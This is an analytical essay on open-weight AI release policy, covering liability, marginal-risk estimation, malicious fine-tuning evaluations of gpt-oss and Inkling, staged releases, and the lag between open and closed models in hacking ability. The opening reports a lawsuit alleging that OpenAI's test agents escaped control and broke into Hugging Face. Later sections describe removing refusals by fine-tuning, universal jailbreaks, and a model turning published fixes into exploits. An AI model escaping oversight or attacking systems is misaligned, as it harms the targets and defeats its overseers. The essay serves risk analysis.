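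California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and deliberately left out protections that it applies to released models. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

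Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It does not claim negligence or product liability. A public nuisance claim lets the state ask a judge to order changes without showing how much each victim lost. Bonta wants such orders, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting the number of people misled could produce a far larger sum, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to OpenAI.

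OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026) that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December, and the allegations remain unproven.

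The EU directive would have offered little help here. Hugging Face could not claim under it because it is a company, and a developer can defend itself by proving that it neither put the product on the market nor into service. A negligence claim could still cover careless testing, whether or not the developer meant to release the model or publish its weights.

### Should responsibility follow control?

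*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the free website-building system Drupal, proposes that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Model developers would answer for training, testing and the decision to release. Companies that build products would answer for what data and tools a model can reach and which actions need human approval, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this with Drupal, where the project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its own code but not for fraud by someone who runs a website with it.

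This approach puts pressure on the people who can still prevent a harm, and it doesn't make a volunteer pay for a bank's decision to let a chatbot move money unsupervised. It also avoids making every developer liable for everything anyone later does with its model, which only the richest companies could afford.

The counter-argument is that publishing the weights is a foreseeable cause of later misuse. Refusals are easy to remove, and Özcan and colleagues warn that misuse can follow almost immediately after release, so a releaser can't claim to be surprised when someone removes them. Its lack of control afterwards is also a weak excuse, because it chose to give that control up. Drupal is an imperfect comparison here because most of its users want the fixes it publishes.

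The Drupal founder accepts that publication is effectively irreversible and counts the release decision among the things a developer controls. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how much that decision should weigh against everything that happens later. The essay gives the example of American bars, which in many states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. Unlike a bartender, an open-weight releaser serves everybody without seeing them, which might excuse it or might be a reason to expect more caution.

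In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General is suing a group that published computer code for 3D-printing guns. The case relies partly on statutes written for such code, so a win would not show that ordinary negligence law covers people who publish dangerous files. For model weights, the argument that harm was foreseeable seems strongest when the releaser's own tests revealed a serious ability that people could not already get elsewhere. It is much weaker when someone uses an ordinary model to write a convincing scam email.

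### When the responsible party cannot pay

Even a rule that holds the right party responsible fails if that party has too little money to cover the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million. But the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Other people bear at least 99% of the expected harm.

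This gives the firm too little reason to be careful. If a $200,000 testing programme would halve the chance of disaster, it would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, far more than the tests cost. But it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $50,000, so a firm that considered only its own costs would skip the tests. It might also release a model that it would hold back if it bore the full risk.

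Negligence can do slightly better than strict liability here. If the same tests cost $60,000, a strictly liable firm would still skip them to save $10,000. Under negligence, a firm that does what the court considers reasonable owes nothing, so running the tests would remove all $100,000 of its expected liability and be worth the cost. This works only if the court would require those tests and could tell whether the firm had run them. If the tests cost $200,000, neither rule would give the firm enough reason to pay for them.

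A victim is unlikely to collect compensation from a modifier nobody can identify, or from a foreign company with no assets where a judgment can be enforced, much as if the defendant had no money. This is a particular problem with open weights, because many small or anonymous parties can modify a model and pass it on. But closed developers may also be unable to pay. Meta, which has released open-weight models, could pay for harms that would bankrupt a small closed developer, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets.

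### What insurance could change

A firm in this position has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm would cost $10 million before the insurer's own costs. The firm would be spending everything it has to remove a liability that it values at $100,000. If the law required full cover before release, the firm would have to make the model safer or not release it. The $200,000 testing programme would cut the premium by $5 million, so the firm would pay for it.

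That depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If it can't, both pay the same premium, and a fully insured firm has even less reason to be careful. An insurer could inspect a closed developer's monitoring every year and raise the premium if standards slipped. With published weights, it would have to judge almost everything before the release, and the copies would remain in use after the policy ended. Under the EU directive, victims generally have ten years from the product's arrival on the market to start a claim, and up to 25 if the injury is slow to appear.

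Insurers would also worry about many claims arriving at once. Car crashes are mostly independent, so premiums from careful drivers cover the few who crash. But a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of people in the same week. Insurers usually cap what they will pay for such risks, which leaves the largest losses with the victims again. Insurance is therefore likely to work better for everyday malfunctions than for the rare disasters that make the judgment-proof problem so serious. The European Commission has to report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

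The directive also allows EU countries to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A fund could compensate people who would get nothing from a lawsuit or an insurer. It would make developers more careful only if their contributions rose with the risks they took.

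## How much risk does an open release add?

The marginal risk of an open release is the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

E stands for expected value, the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose criminals with AI tools would do $1 billion of damage next year without a certain release and $1.05 billion with it. The marginal risk is then $50 million. It stays $50 million even if criminals use the new model for half of their attacks, because they would have carried out most of those attacks with other tools. The marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

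Marginal risk is always an estimate, because nobody can observe the world both with and without the release. It is still usually easier to estimate than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the total reliably, but researchers can at least compare one model with another. The comparison also keeps precautions in proportion, since there is little point in withholding a model over information that people can already find with a search engine. Researchers should state marginal risk as an amount of harm rather than a percentage increase, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

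### Six steps, with a hacking example

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure for examining one kind of misuse at a time. One of its examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security flaws.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to governments.
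2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it fails, and free testing kits such as Metasploit. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies put several layers of protection around their systems, run the same detection tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
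4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one to automate this work. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably catch such misuse, because much of the search for flaws is legitimate.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models could extend fuzzers to more code and help analysts understand malicious files.
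6. State the assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, the resulting models took little skill or computing power to use, and there were already victims.

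The researchers also checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argued that none of the six, by itself, showed that open models had increased the risk, but they did not call the studies wrong. Incomplete analysis is not evidence that the risk was small, though people who favour open release could easily read it that way.

The conclusion about hacking is also less reliable now. By 2026, AI models were finding thousands of serious flaws, so the assumption about the balance between attack and defence needs new evidence. Kapoor and colleagues expected to revise such judgements as models improved. They also acknowledged that their procedure cannot weigh risks against benefits or deal with threats nobody has thought of.

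### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Fine-tuning can remove a published model's refusals, so testing the model as released reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment of open weights. In such an assessment, the releaser trains away the refusals, may then train the model further in the dangerous skill, and compares the result with models people can already use.

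OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser. Its training material included laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. They trained a second version on 264 hacking puzzles.

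For biology, the researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing.

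The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Every version of gpt-oss matched o3 or fell below it, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching copied code in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

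According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group decided that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also judged that the release might add a little to the biological ability available in open models, without significantly advancing it.

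The second conclusion is probably fair for biology, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, and so probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The conclusion about the worst case is weaker. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure what it added beyond the open models of the time. Test scores also omit practical matters such as the cost of running a model.

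OpenAI invited outside criticism of its method. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. But OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. The exercise also did not cover the possibility that a biology company would retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the new version. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them.

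### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Its staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge. Four outside organisations got early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in those fields, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tried to provoke general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dual-use tests on hacking and weapons.

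The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what those models already allowed. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It had also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of use, would let more people use a harmful ability. OpenAI's test scores did not measure this.

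Outsiders have less information here than they do for gpt-oss. The company's explanation gives no scores and does not name the comparison models, so a reader cannot tell whether "comparable" means slightly weaker or slightly stronger. It describes training the models to comply, but does not mention training them in biology or hacking, as OpenAI did. The test is therefore good evidence of what happens when someone removes the refusals, but weaker evidence about the worst case.

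The verdict also depended on when it was reached. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 two weeks after the release of Inkling-Small, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, a model much better at hacking than Inkling could have passed the same comparison.

Both companies did more testing than most open-weight developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for testing open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

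### How small additions accumulate

Releases that each pass this kind of comparison can still add up to a large increase in risk. If ten releases each add 5% to the risk left by the last, the total rises by 63%, because 1.05^10 is about 1.63. Starting from $1 billion in expected annual damage, the first release adds $50 million and the tenth adds $78 million, since each 5% applies to a larger total. By the fifteenth release, expected damage has more than doubled.

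The public bears the $630 million a year that the first ten releases add. Each releaser can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, which also helps it against a negligence claim. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions reject that defence and hold each owner liable, but nobody knows whether they would treat model releases the same way.

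Marginal risk comparisons work poorly when several parties could each cause the same disaster, even if their risks don't compound. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.2%. With only two developers, it would still be 96%. Each could therefore claim a marginal risk of about three percentage points despite its own 80% risk. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares this reasoning to that of a careless pathogen laboratory that considers itself responsible only for what it adds to the risks other laboratories are taking.

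The 63% figure assumes that every release adds risk. Ten equally capable models would add far less than ten successively better ones, because an attacker who has the first gains little from the rest. The others may still add some risk. Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not have heard of the most dangerous model available, may find it hard to switch to, or may do more harm by combining two models with different strengths. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because a second model that gives bad medical advice harms its own users whether or not the first one does the same.

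Noisy tests make it hard to notice risk accumulating from one release to the next. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some of their tests, so each model in a series could be slightly better than the last but look no different. They warn about this and advise releasers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparisons with a releaser's own previous open model as a slippery slope.

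An open release can also lead closed developers to relax their precautions. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed it to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the other developer's. If a closed developer used such a clause in response to an open release, any resulting harm would count towards the marginal risk of that release. Neither OpenAI's study of gpt-oss nor Thinking Machines' assessment measured this effect.

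### Three proposed remedies

Measuring every release against a fixed baseline would stop each one from raising the standard of comparison for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one set by the most dangerous models already available. Companies often don't say which they use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how a fixed baseline might work in practice. It uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert review to estimate how likely each step of an attack would be without language models, then estimates how much the models add.

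Measured against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example would show the full 63% increase. That figure reflects the accumulated risk, but it is a poor guide to whether the tenth developer should publish. Because the other nine models are already out, withholding the tenth would prevent only $78 million of the $630 million in added damage. A fixed baseline also becomes more speculative with age, as it gets harder to say what attackers would be doing today if nobody had built these models.

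*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites, as a precedent for marginal risk, a European transport regulators' rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule suits railways better than open weights because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the risks don't accumulate, while a new open-weight model adds to the earlier ones that people can still download.

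An absolute limit addresses total risk directly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argued that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal comparisons safely. In the example, a limit of $1.5 billion a year would allow the first eight releases but not the ninth. The ninth developer might reasonably complain that its model was no worse than the others. Developers would also have a reason to publish early, before their rivals used up the allowance. Someone would have to divide the allowance among developers and measure the total, and no single company can do either.

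A company can more easily set an absolute limit on its own models' abilities, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold. Such a limit will hold only if the company keeps to it when others don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a marginal-risk clause for making the risk one company tolerates depend on what others do.

The answer most favourable to open release takes better defences into account. If hospitals and software makers become harder to attack, society can tolerate more capable models. Thinking Machines considers how ready defenders are in its release decisions, and Tse and colleagues consider society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Open models can also strengthen defences. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself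 when OpenAI's agents broke in.

But a releaser should get credit only for defences that its release made possible. If companies would have fixed their software anyway, the improvement appears in the estimates both with and without the release, and mostly cancels out. Several releasers could also claim the same improvement. Suppose better defences cut the final $1.63 billion by a fifth, to $1.3 billion. Each of the ten releasers could count that whole cut against its own 5% increase and report that it had made the world safer, although the total had risen by 30%. A releaser should also get little credit for a defence that few hospitals have installed. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that criminals can change tactics within a week but hospitals can't.

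The three remedies would work better together. A fixed baseline can track how much total risk has changed, an absolute limit can set the point at which to stop, and marginal risk can show how much difference the next release would make. Tse and colleagues take a step in this direction by telling developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. But they leave that review to the developers, who each have an interest in concluding that one more release is acceptable.

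### Closed or open models as the baseline

People who agree on the date of the baseline can still disagree about which models belong in it. Closed models are usually more capable than open ones, but an attacker has to get past their safeguards. Suppose a new open-weight model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks once someone removes its refusals. The table uses invented figures to show how the choice of baseline models changes the result.

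| Compared with | Tasks completed | Apparent effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The best closed model, with no safeguards | 60% | 10 points worse, so no added risk |
| The same closed model, as an attacker finds it | 10% | 40 points better, so a large added risk |
| The best existing open-weight model | 45% | 5 points better, so a small added risk |

How much risk GLM-5.2 added depends on what it is compared with. Z.AI published the open-weight model in June 2026, and CAISI (2026) found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. Closed developers had released stronger models since, so a comparison of ability alone suggests that GLM-5.2 added no risk. But it added a great deal compared with what an attacker could readily get from Claude. The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or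 dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 also added some risk compared with other open-weight models, since CAISI judged it probably the most capable of them at the time of its release.

The estimated risk of an open release can depend as much on the test as on the model. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports that GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to closed models on short, well-defined tasks. But it solved none of the challenges in a set that required long chains of dependent steps, where Claude Opus 4.6 and two other closed models did better. On these results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models looks small for attackers who need help with a single difficult step, but large for attacks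 that run from start to finish without human help.

OpenAI's choice of baseline for gpt-oss favoured release. Wallace and colleagues compared the model in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which assumed that attackers could already use o3's full ability. They defended this as an upper estimate of what someone could obtain by tricking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, reusable prompts that get past a model's safeguards, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But o3 without refusals is still a generous baseline, because a real attacker would also have to avoid bans and might lose access halfway through.

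The definition of marginal risk resolves much of this dispute. The world without the release contains both closed and open models, and an attacker will use whichever works best in practice. In the invented example, the existing open-weight model works best, so the release adds five percentage points. If the best open-weight model could complete only 15% of the tasks, the same release would add 35. A releaser should therefore compare its model with closed models that have their safeguards in place and with open models whose refusals have been removed.

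Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive review for open releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. The lighter measures could therefore apply to a model that is well below the best closed ones but far ahead of every other open model, which is when it would help an attacker most. Their separate advice to set lower danger thresholds for open weights than for closed ones would catch some of these cases.

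The added risk also depends on how soon a rival would have published a similar model. Open models now lag closed ones in hacking by less than the six to ten months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. A releaser might argue that another company would soon have published an equally capable model, so its own release only brings the harm forward by a few months. Those months can matter a great deal if defenders need them to fix vulnerable software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if every company uses this argument, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

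## What does a staged release buy, and for whom?

Months of delay help only if somebody uses them to prepare. Developers who stage a release try to encourage this by giving some people early access to the model or a weaker version of it. OpenAI made the best-known early attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs.

### GPT-2: small versions first

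OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights. It let a few press outlets try the full model through an interface. It then published versions with 355 million weights in May, 774 million on 20 August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November.

OpenAI said it was worried about malicious use. A spam filter can recognise text that has circulated before, but GPT-2 generated new text each time. OpenAI also showed that it could tune the model to produce endless positive or negative product reviews. Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter calling for the release of the full model and comparing it with Photoshop, which had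 done little lasting damage because everyone knew people could fake pictures with it.

By November OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it published the largest version. The critics may have been right about the model. But OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies, so it could have missed misuse.

The delay also stopped working before OpenAI ended it, because in August other researchers published a replica, OpenGPT-2, that cost about $50,000 in computing. Staging kept a model of this kind out of general circulation for about six months, and nobody knows whether that prevented any harm. It did give researchers time to work on detecting the full model's writing, because OpenAI published samples from all four versions in May, six months before it released the largest.

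### Glasswing: chosen users first

In 2026, developers usually stage a release by user instead of by model size, so the first group gets the full model. On 7 April, for example, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million of free use and ruled out a general release of that model.

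On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October it moved the members into a wider programme for security professionals, with three levels of access and newer models. By then the first partners had spent six months in Glasswing, and they kept their access afterwards.

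Their head start over attackers was shorter than that. In late September, five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, citing the open-weight GLM-5.3 as the example. The organisations that joined in June had a head start of less than four months.

Sceptics doubt that Mythos Preview was so far ahead. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of hacking tests and that its launch brought no catastrophe. The two models were close, although Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. However, the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that those safeguards were adequate, but little evidence of what would have happened without them.

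OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model, and until the summer it also chose the members itself. Glasswing is easier to assess because Anthropic has published running figures on it.

Thinking Machines has proposed a longer path that could end in open weights. Defenders would get access first, to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers could examine its inner workings. The public would use a monitored service before anyone could download the weights, which would show the company how people try to misuse the model while it could still intervene. Thinking Machines adds that a release can stop at any stage, and that the stages need to move quickly because lessons about an old model soon lose their value.

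The proposal does not yet include a rule for moving from one stage to the next. The company says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving ahead, what should pause the process or how to measure defenders' readiness, and it plans to publish a fuller framework. Until then, the company could end a staged release for good reasons or because it wants its weights on the market.

Open-weight releasers have so far moved much faster. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. It promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, less than two weeks after launch, as Maier reports. The hosted stage lets outsiders test the model before its release becomes irreversible, but leaves hardly any time to repair software.

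### What defenders have fixed

Glasswing's partners found serious flaws quickly. Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the total at more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it publicly.

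Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and had found 23,019 possible flaws by the same date. The model rated 6,202 of these as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

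The number was low partly because it was still early, since software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people to check reports and write repairs, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and objected that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

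Fixes continued to lag far behind findings. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public list of these flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings in early September, of which Anthropic had reported 2,096 to maintainers and marked 202 as fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the totals at 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

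Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so this does not show that defenders ignored more than 99% of the flaws. They had fixed about a tenth of those that Anthropic had reported by September. The larger delay was in checking findings before reporting them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings by October. The new service offers free scans to projects that ask for them, but VulnCheck complains that it shifts the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

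EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported at the end of November that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%, compared with VulnCheck's earlier count of 217. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from new repairs and how much from a different way of counting.

These totals exclude repairs the partners made to their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their software quietly, so outsiders cannot count those repairs. Glasswing probably did the most good through these repairs, because a company can assign staff to fix a flaw in its own code without persuading anyone else. Customers using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through another Anthropic product,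 mainly because they were working on their own code. Those flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious, but the comparison suggests that control over the code affected the number of repairs more than access to the most powerful model did.

A repair also protects users only once they have installed it, and publishing one can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. Using $1,000 worth of computing, the model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords. Even a fast, well-organised defender like Mozilla, one of the early successes of restricted access, can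 therefore lose part of its head start between writing a fix and delivering it.

### How far open-weight models trail

A closed developer cannot control how long defenders' head start lasts, because it ends when someone else publishes an equally capable model that anyone can run without safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated this lag by pairing each of two open-weight models with the closed model it matched in capability and comparing their release dates.

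AISI used 70 short tasks that test skills such as attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a compiled program does. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten years. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

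| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases | Cost per task, open model | Cost per task, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs cover only tasks that both models in a row solved every time, at the developers' advertised prices.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.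 An attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model cost as much as one with Opus.

The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

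The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results do not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI had only a few such networks and treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate covers only hacking and cannot be applied to biology.

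Later measurements mostly agree with it. In July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI also report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. Measured by first completion, the gap was only about three months, but the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and an attacker would value that reliability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on its own long challenges. No publicly tested model could solve any of them at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too, though the best closed models remain clearly more reliable.

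Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests to put GLM-5.3 at the longer end of AISI's range. In December, AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November.

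Danger can rise even if the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, because both keep improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models four to seven months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

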